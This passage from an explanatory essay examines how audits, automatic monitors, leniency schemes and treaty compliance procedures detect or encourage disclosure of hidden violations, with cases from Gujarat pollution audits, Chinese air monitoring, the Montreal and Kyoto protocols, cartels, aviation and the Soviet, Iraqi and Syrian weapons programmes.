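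Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

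Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Result near the end of the trial | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
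| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely passed | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors passed 93% of plants on particulates, while the repeat checks found 59% over the limit. Like the whale lengths, the false readings clustered just inside the legal limit. Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

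Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

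The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who got higher pay without repeat checks could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Even with repeat checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't assigned at random. Duflo and colleagues also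 warn that the effect could fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Air monitors that report by themselves

Automatic monitoring avoids relying on an honest auditor to pass on readings. China's central government had relied on city officials to report air pollution while also setting them targets for reducing it, as VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) explains. Officials could therefore meet a target by underreporting pollution. The government began switching to automatic monitoring in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

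In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) looked for manipulation by comparing reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Across 654 such comparisons, the reported level rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

Suppose a city reports an average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre in the weeks before the switch to automatic readings and 135 in the weeks after it. Weather, traffic and factory output all affect the true level, but there is no reason for them to change sharply on exactly that day. A cold spell might coincide with the switch in one city, but not in many cities that switched on different dates. So the likely cause of the increase is a change in how the cities reported pollution. If the automatic readings are right, the earlier figures were on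 average about a quarter too low (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 26%).

An earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues reports that the gap was larger in poorer cities and in those with worse pollution. Officials in the most polluted cities presumably had the most to hide, so this fits manipulation better than new instruments that read higher everywhere, which could also have produced a sudden jump. Poor cities may also have had badly maintained instruments, so some of the gap could be honest error. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents too.

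Automation doesn't remove every opportunity to cheat. Officials who can reach a station could block its air inlet or spray water nearby, and whoever buys and maintains the equipment may have interests of their own. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), on pollution control in China, describes how collusive ties formed through procurement led to under-reporting.

### Where detection fails

In all these cases, a violation is detected only if the check covers the place where it happens, the check reveals it, and the checker reports it. The detection probability p is the product of these three chances, so p is low if any one of them is low.

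In Gujarat the weak point was the auditor's honesty. For every 100 over-limit readings in the repeat checks near the end of the trial, auditors reported about 35 under the old rules and about 86 under the new ones. With a discovery penalty of 100 and no penalty for disclosure, raising p from 0.35 to 0.86 would raise the largest concealment value at which a violator would still confess from about 54 to about 614.

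These figures cover only the chimneys and outlets that auditors sampled. If a plant released half its waste through a hidden pipe, an auditor would have no chance of catching that half, so p for all its waste would average about 0.43 even under the new rules.

Paris Agreement reviewers already look at every report that arrives, and the reporting government neither chooses nor pays them, so Gujarat's reforms to how auditors are assigned and paid would add little. Reviewers would gain much more from fuel-tax records, unannounced access to meters or an independent estimate of emissions.

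### Can states be audited like factories?

Government authority backed both the audits in Gujarat and the monitors in China. A court made the audits compulsory, and in the year before the trial the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Beijing could order its cities to accept automatic stations. A sovereign state, by contrast, has to agree to each check and can usually withdraw from the agreement later.

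States that have agreed to inspection could adopt parts of the Gujarat design without a higher authority. They could pay inspectors from a common fund, assign them at random and have a second team repeat a sample of their measurements. This would have helped on the Soviet whaling ships, where the observers came from the whaling industry of a country that was buying the meat. The same measures would also suit domestic regulation of firms, including AI companies that hire their own outside auditors.

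It is hard to get states to agree to effective review. A government with a valuable secret will prefer reviewers who are independent but unable to find anything, and it can defend that preference as respect for sovereignty. Even EU governments, which already shared courts and a budget, as parties to most treaties do not, gave Eurostat audit powers only after the Greek scandal.

Accurate audits may also have less effect when the violator is a state. In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution were those that risked losing their electricity, while plants facing only mild penalties changed little. A treaty committee that can only offer advice might receive accurate reports of violations and see no change in the state's conduct.

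Automatic measurement transfers best to treaties when the instruments are outside the territory of the state being monitored, like the Korean and Japanese stations that helped to locate China's CFC-11 emissions. Instruments inside the territory are less secure, because the national government itself may have a reason to block a sensor's air inlet. Beijing, by contrast, wanted true figures from its cities and controlled the network that supplied them. Other parties to a treaty could ask for tamper-proof seals and unannounced visits to the sensors, but the government would have to agree to those too.

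## Reporting without punishment

Many lawyers and diplomats think a treaty committee that can only offer advice is a better design than one that can punish, because most governments that break a treaty do not mean to. They have some good evidence for this view when governments fall short openly, but much less when governments hide what they are doing.

### The case for help over penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known argument for this view in *On Compliance*. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, but concede that nobody can prove or disprove this. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, so they have less reason to break them later. Ministries then follow the rules out of routine, because weighing the pros and cons each time would take too much effort. An official who wants to break a treaty openly has to persuade colleagues who feel bound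 by it.

When a state fails to comply, they think the cause is usually one of three things. The treaty may be ambiguous. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for instance, required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory", and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from its border. The state may also lack the capacity to comply. Keeping a promise to cut pollution depends on what thousands of factories and drivers do, so the government needs laws, inspectors and money. Most of the gaps in early reports under the Montreal Protocol, for example, came from developing countries that couldn't supply the data without help. The third cause is time. Large economic changes take years, so a country may look non-compliant when it is only partway through.

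On this view sanctions are mostly misplaced, because a fine doesn't help a ministry that doesn't know how to count refrigerators. Sanctions are also costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer rules, technical aid and openness about who is complying. They argue that openness deters even deliberate violators, because a high chance of discovery reduces their expected gain.

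That is true, but only if discovery is very likely. If a violator that is caught only has to stop, its hidden activity is still worth (1 − p)v to it on average. With v = 50, that is 40 if p = 0.2 but only 5 if p = 0.9, which may not justify the effort of hiding.

It is also hard to know how rare deliberate violations are, because the successful ones stay hidden. Chayes and Chayes rely on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" to say that such violations are infrequent. In a footnote, they write that members of the whaling convention complied fully with their quotas and whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Their article appeared in spring 1993, a few months before Yablokov's speech about Soviet whaling.

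### Do treaties succeed because they ask little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that most states comply with most treaties, but they think this is weak evidence about enforcement. They compare it to a school board that cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and then counts wrong notes at its concerts. If the number doesn't rise, the board may conclude that rehearsals were useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. States may likewise avoid treaties that they would be tempted to break.

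The depth of cooperation is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each would gain by breaking the deal while the other kept it. If one breaks it, the other punishes it by suspending the deal for a while. With the model's illustrative figures, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs. A cut of about 37% needs the threat of permanent suspension, and no suspension can protect a deeper cut.

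Studies suggest that the Montreal Protocol at first required little more than the cuts producers were already prepared to make. Some violations of other treaties were deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Clearer wording or technical aid would not have helped, because Japan knew it was breaking the treaty.

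Oil tankers are a more hopeful case. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to more than thirty times the limit. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Violations became easier to see and more expensive at the same time, so the case doesn't show which change did more to improve compliance.

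Depth is difficult to measure because it requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues also have to explain several arms treaties from around the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts without providing for penalties. They suggest that the Soviet collapse made those cuts much easier than they looked. This may be right, but it also shows how hard their theory is to refute, since one can usually argue afterwards that a successful treaty required little.

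### How the Montreal Protocol handles a shortfall

By the mid-1990s the Montreal Protocol required much more, including an end to most production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in industrialised countries by 1996. In 1992 its parties had adopted a procedure for handling violations, which Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition*.

A case can begin with a complaint from another party, a concern raised by the secretariat, or a government's admission that it can't comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten parties questions the government, looks for an "amicable solution", and sends its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. The meeting can provide money or technical help, but it can also issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as trade in the controlled chemicals or access to funding.

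Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the committee's work up to December 1995. In 16 cases the committee asked a government to explain why it had persistently failed to report data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended withdrawing its developing-country status, which would have deprived it of funding and extra time to comply. It then sent the missing data within days.

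Victor also found that the committee had paid little attention to data quality. In 1995, five developing countries reported figures that put them above the consumption limit for special treatment. Kuwait said its figure contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate used to calculate its consumption per head. Each correction brought the country back under the limit. The corrections may have been honest, but a country cheating to keep its funding would have made similar claims.

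Every case about the phase-out itself reached the committee because the country concerned had raised it. Victor sees this as a strength of the procedure, since governments seldom report themselves if they expect to be put on trial. But it also means the committee heard only from governments that were willing to talk, and no government came forward about the secret CFC-11 production of the 2010s.

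### Russia misses its deadline

In October 1994 Russia warned the other parties that it might not be able to comply, and the following May it said it would miss the 1996 deadline. Although Russia had not called this a formal admission, the committee treated it as one.

Russia was still within its limits, but only because its economic collapse had cut factory output. It asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new restrictions on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. Russia also pointed out that it was supposed to pay into a fund for countries that were by some measures richer.

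The parties settled the terms in December 1995, over Russia's objections. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep exporting the chemicals to former Soviet states that were not classed as developing countries, provided that it stopped those states from reselling them. It had to report each year on its progress and its trade. The parties recommended that donors consider helping, but if questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, payment would depend on resolving them with the committee. The parties never formally granted the extension.

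The protocol's own fund could pay only for developing countries, so the money had to come from elsewhere. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, opened a programme for former communist countries in 1995, according to a GEF project evaluation. In October 1998 ten donor countries committed a further $19 million to compensate Russian producers for closing their factories, as edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported. Russia missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000 and in effect took the five years it had asked for, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* records that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out.

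Russia would have gained very little by staying silent. It was the main supplier to the region, so other governments would soon have noticed that it was still producing. In the disclosure condition, the penalty d for confessing was arguably negative, because the admission opened the way to aid. Russia also kept much of the concealment value v for a while, since it didn't have to close its factories at once.

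The committee also chose not to put the debts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine on its agenda, although they owed half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions to the protocol's fund. Victor suggests that pressing them on the debt might have deterred them from coming forward. He also mentions evidence that Russia was a large source of illegally traded chemicals, something it had not volunteered.

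Chayes and Chayes could fairly claim the outcome as a success for assistance. Downs and colleagues could reply that the parties had restricted Russia's trade and could withhold its aid. Russia would have lost more of its export markets if it had left the treaty. The case doesn't show that assistance alone would have been enough.

### Kyoto's penalties for a bad inventory

The compliance committee of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and a separate enforcement branch, which could penalise industrialised countries. These countries could trade emission allowances with one another, so a false emissions inventory could have put worthless allowances on the market. A country whose inventory system did not meet the rules could lose the right to trade.

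The rules also discouraged gaps in the data. If reviewers found a faulty figure and the government didn't correct it, the reviewers could replace it with a cautious estimate that was unlikely to favour the country. This was a mild form of the scepticism that Milgrom recommends to buyers.

Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights. Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year* reports that the government had no expert service of its own and had hired the National Observatory of Athens to compile its inventories. The contract ran out in early 2007, and the ministry did nothing to continue the work. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), the enforcement branch issued a preliminary finding on 6 March 2008 and confirmed it on 17 April after considering a further submission from Greece. Greece sent revised reports and plans in July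 and October, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. The branch restored its right to trade in November.

The suspension seems to have worked quickly, but Greece had neglected its inventory, and nothing suggests it was hiding emissions. Chayes and Chayes would count a missing inventory team as a lack of capacity, but Greece could easily afford one. A modest penalty can be better than aid when a government has the means to report properly and hasn't bothered.

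The branch later suspended the rights of several other countries, including Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, and restored them once the countries had fixed the problems. Reviewers could find these problems by reading documents and questioning officials, but they could not have found a false figure for diesel that way.

A country could avoid Kyoto's penalty for missing its emissions target by leaving the protocol. For every tonne over the target, a country was to lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. Canada was far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its environment minister said that staying and buying enough allowances would cost about C$14 billion. Canada left a year later and never faced the penalty. The discovery penalty c in a treaty therefore can't be much higher than what a country would lose by leaving.

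### What the Paris committee can do

The Paris Agreement has no enforcement branch. Its compliance committee of 12 experts must open a case when a party has not submitted a climate target or a mandatory report. The committee can talk to the government, help it approach funders, recommend a plan of action, or publish a finding that the document is missing.

The committee has much less freedom to question a report once a government has submitted it. It can do so only if expert reviewers have found "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules and the government agrees to discuss them. Such inconsistencies are departures from the required format and methods, so a false figure calculated by the right method would not normally qualify.

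The committee first met in 2020 and has since dealt mainly with missing documents. Some of the 13 parties that completed their mandatory reporting between September 2025 and July 2026 may have been responding to the committee, while others were probably finishing late reports anyway. It is too early to tell how the committee will handle persistent faults.

### When other countries punish an honest report

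Even if a treaty has no penalties, other governments can badly hurt a country that reports honestly. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments adopted the present version in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS. WHO can now act on news reports or tips from doctors and ask a government to confirm them, which raises the detection probability p.

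Under the regulations, travel restrictions should rest on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary, but countries face no penalty for ignoring this. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it the next day. Britain banned flights from six countries in the region within about a day, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions too. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science.

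A government that expects to lose trade and tourism if it reports an outbreak may decide to wait. Suppose reporting would cost it $100 million. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and a 50% chance that it spreads and costs the country $150 million. The expected cost of silence is $75 million, so the government waits, although its neighbours would much prefer that it report the outbreak.

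In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Catherine Worsnop used data on how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test whether fear of trade and travel barriers delays reporting. If delays were due only to weak laboratories and too few doctors, the threat of barriers should make no difference. Worsnop found that both unwillingness and inability to report contributed to delays, and concluded that governments need protection from the economic cost of reporting as well as better surveillance. The two causes are difficult to separate because nobody can directly observe when a government first knew of an outbreak. Many of the outbreaks also predate the 2005 International Health Regulations.

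South Africa is a partial counterexample. Its scientists kept publishing their findings after the travel bans, and in 2022 they reported two more Omicron variants. They worked in universities and public laboratories with close links abroad and could share results quickly. A ministry that controlled all the laboratories could have delayed the reports more easily.

Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States had rejected them. They add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and arrangements to help poorer countries find funding. A new committee of governments will oversee the rules in a "non-punitive" way. These changes should help countries that can't detect outbreaks, but they don't compensate a country that loses trade because it reported one, or penalize governments that impose needless travel bans.

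### Why cartels confess

Firms that secretly agree to fix prices know they are breaking the law, yet many have confessed. In the United States, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape criminal prosecution. The Justice Department began offering leniency in 1978, but only about one firm a year applied. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to come forward before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to about one a month.

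The offer works partly because cartel members have to worry about one another. Suppose a firm would face a penalty of 100 if caught and expects another 30 in profits from the cartel (v = 30). Confessing with immunity costs it the 30 in profits. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.2, silence costs it 0.2 × 130 = 26 on average, so it stays quiet. But suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a partner will confess first. The chance of being caught rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the expected cost of silence rises to about 31. The firm should then confess, and since its partners can do the same calculation, each has more reason to hurry.

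Only the first firm to cooperate gets full immunity, and the others can face large penalties. In 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million in the United States for fixing vitamin prices, and BASF agreed to pay $225 million. Rhône-Poulenc, which had cooperated first, paid no criminal fine.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) tested the effect of the 1993 policy. A fall in the number of cartels discovered could mean that there are fewer cartels or that they are hiding better, so Miller looked at how discoveries changed over time. If leniency improved detection, discoveries should jump when it began, as existing cartels came to light. If it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. American cases from 1985 to 2005 followed that pattern. Miller's model implied that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that the rate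 at which cartels formed fell by about as much. These figures depend on the model because nobody knows how many cartels were never found.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

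The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later learns of it from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

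Little enforcement was necessary because a pilot gains almost nothing by keeping quiet. The flight is over, so v is close to zero, and a report is an easy precaution in case a controller noticed the error. Pilots also benefit when others learn of a hazard. The same approach might suit reports of accidents with AI systems, as long as a company had no profitable activity to protect by hiding them. It would do much less to reveal a programme that somebody wanted to continue.

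### Running both tracks in one agreement

A government that tries to comply but falls short needs help and time, and it must not face much of a penalty for asking. The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure works this way, and the Paris Agreement's committee could do the same for countries that lack staff. Governments that deliberately conceal violations should face a real chance of discovery and a serious penalty, because otherwise leniency gives them little reason to report. One agreement can include both approaches, as the Kyoto Protocol did on paper, but someone has to decide which one applies to each violator.

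Sorting violators by intent would be difficult, because a government caught cheating can always blame a typing error or an overworked ministry. If it then receives the same lenient treatment as a government that came forward, c falls to d. The disclosure condition becomes d + v ≤ p(d + v), which can hold only if discovery is certain, so a treaty that forgives everyone gives a deliberate violator no reason to confess.

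Cartel law uses the more practical test of whether the violator came forward before anyone else exposed the violation. A treaty could offer aid and a low penalty to any government that reports its own violation first, and impose a much higher penalty if others find it. Reviewers wouldn't need to judge the government's motives. The rule would be harsh on a government that did not know about its own violation, such as leaking gas wells. To soften it, the treaty could let governments list their unreliable figures in advance, get help improving them, and correct them later without penalty.

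Advisers would also need some distance from those who punish, as NASA has from the FAA, or governments would not let the advisers see their problems. The separation can't be complete, because an adviser who comes across a hidden factory would have to report it. Otherwise, governments could safely reveal secrets to advisers and still keep them from everyone else.

Few treaties have the penalties such a scheme requires, and a state often runs less risk of exposure than a cartel. A price-fixing firm's partners can report it, whereas a government that runs a secret programme alone has to worry only about foreign intelligence services, any treaty inspectors, and its own staff.

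## Secret weapons programmes under treaties that rely on declarations

The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria all ran secret weapons programmes while they were parties to treaties that banned the weapons. Each filed declarations, the formal statements of what a party holds or does under an agreement, but left the secret work out. Outsiders learned most of the truth only after insiders defected, a war was lost or a government fell.

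### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspection body. About two years later the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Its secret task was to turn diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. The civilian cover was believable because much the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

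In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet collapse, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. This physical evidence was about as good as that on CFC-11, but it came fifteen years late because the government controlled access to the city.

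In 1986 the treaty's parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to a United Nations briefing. The first were due in 1987. That October the Soviet Union admitted that its military ran at least four laboratories capable of experimenting with biological warfare agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. But its declarations omitted the weapons programme every year until the country broke up, which shows that a party can disclose a laboratory and still conceal the work done there.

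In the mid-1980s the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It also accused the Soviets of supplying toxins to their allies in Southeast Asia. Many scientists came to reject the second accusation because samples of the supposed poison were largely bee droppings. The first accusation was correct, but the evidence against the second gave readers some reason to doubt it too.

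### What the defectors revealed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. The British government did not make his account public. Five months later a member of parliament asked whether the Soviet Union was reducing its capacity to make chemical and biological weapons. The defence minister replied that any production would breach the biological convention, and that the Soviet Union had stated it was complying (UK Parliament, *Chemical and Biological Weapons*). Britain and the United States raised the matter with Soviet leaders in private.

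This pressure led to a first round of visits in January 1991, when British and American experts went to four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made them suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, helped manage the concealment. He joined the return visit to American sites that December and, by his own account, saw no sign of the American weapons programme his superiors had told him about.

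He defected to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He could describe far more of the programme than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. Other specialists dispute some of his later claims, including one that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses.

The official admission also came in 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union broke up. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the anthrax outbreak, banned offensive work that April. Russia then filed a declaration that acknowledged a programme running from 1946 to March 1992 but gave few details. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let experts visit one another's sites. The experts saw several civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits stopped, so outsiders still don't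 know what the military kept. The US government says Russia has an offensive programme today, which Russia denies, and the public can't judge who is right.

### Biological declarations today

More parties now file biological declarations. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, counts 106 for 2023 and 113 for 2024, with 101 submitted by August 2025. The treaty has almost 190 parties, so about 60% filed in 2024.

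The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year, so the filing rate would not have exposed Biopreparat. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, point to doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and add that few people analyse them. Parties can also withhold their declarations from the public. The treaty still has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. In 2026 a working group was still negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty. The BioWeapons Prevention Project thought the group could agree if every delegation had the political will.

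### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

As a party to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to count the fuel for its research reactors, and the count matched the declaration. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and had secretly made a few grams of plutonium with the help of a declared reactor.

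After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel before inspectors could react. The inspectors counted the fuel that November and found it all there, so their count did not reveal the plan. War later interrupted the programme.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes in full and gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq's first declaration was false. A defector told the Americans that Iraq had large electromagnets for enriching uranium. The United States had used this method in the Second World War, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. In June, inspectors acting on American intelligence arrived at a military site as trucks were leaving with the magnets. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. The following month Iraq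 admitted to working on three enrichment methods.

### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares 100 kg of uranium and keeps another 20 kg in a building it has not mentioned. Inspectors who weigh the declared stock will find 100 kg. The declaration is correct but covers only 83% of the uranium, and the inspectors can't calculate that figure without knowing about the other 20 kg.

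The IAEA's agreements with most countries already covered all their nuclear material, and the agency could ask for a special inspection at undeclared sites, but its inspectors had concentrated on what governments declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved as a model in 1997, gave inspectors the means to look for what those declarations left out.

Besides nuclear material, a government that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, the factories that produce parts for enrichment machines, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, which may show how far the uranium was enriched even after a thorough cleaning. The government can cover equipment that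 is secret for other reasons, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

The extra information lets inspectors look for inconsistencies. If a country's mines produce 50 tonnes of uranium a year, its fuel factory uses 30 and it exports 15, inspectors will ask about the other 5. To hide the 5 tonnes, the government would have to falsify several sets of records consistently, much as Soviet whalers had to make their invented catches match the oil they brought home.

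If nothing looks wrong, the IAEA can conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared material in the country as a whole. It now draws this conclusion for around 70 countries. The conclusion depends on how thoroughly inspectors looked, since nobody can prove that a secret building doesn't exist. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but a government with something to hide can refuse it, or stop applying it as Iran did in 2021.

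### Syria's changing declaration

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after its forces had killed more than 1,100 people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) records that other countries supplied ships and ports to remove them, and that by January 2016 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of the main stocks.

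Western governments at first believed the declaration. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official told a parliamentary committee that Canada and its main partners had checked it against their intelligence and judged it "pretty accurate", although they wanted more detail on some points.

Syria then kept amending its declaration. Reuters' *UN cites concerns over possible gaps in Syria's declared chemical arms* (2014) counted four amendments in the first year. There were 17 by September 2023 and 20 by the time the government fell, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The first 17 added a production facility, several thousand munitions, and research on five chemical agents. They also added four research facilities, including the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which was central to the programme.

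Syria mostly made these additions after inspectors had found gaps, although even an honest government may need to correct its figures. OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* lists 25 visits, more than 70 interviews and more than 160 samples. Syria said many original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them. Its officials attended every interview and received copies of the recordings, so witnesses could hardly speak freely. From April 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. In 2023 the OPCW still could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of chemicals and several thousand large munitions.

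The strongest evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete came from chemical attacks. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible for releasing sarin in April 2017, after it had supposedly given up all its stocks. The treaty's members reasoned in 2018 that it must have kept or made chemical weapons it had not declared. In 2021 they suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. This was a very small penalty (c in the disclosure condition) for a government using the weapons in a war for its survival.

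### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had received information suggesting there were more than 100 others. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these sites, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

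In June the government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the newly found munitions (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Inspectors confirmed in August that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that the bombs were empty, so the missing chemicals remain unexplained. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency (SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*).

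That month, a minister told the treaty's members that the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)). Assad's government had given the assessment team little more than 100 documents.

Even so, the OPCW does not yet accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and 19 of the 26 problems it has raised since 2014 are still open. The new government doesn't know everything its predecessor did, and Assad's officials hid or destroyed some of the records. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after somebody reported them to the OPCW. Syria's UN ambassador also blames Israeli air strikes for cancelled inspections (Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*).

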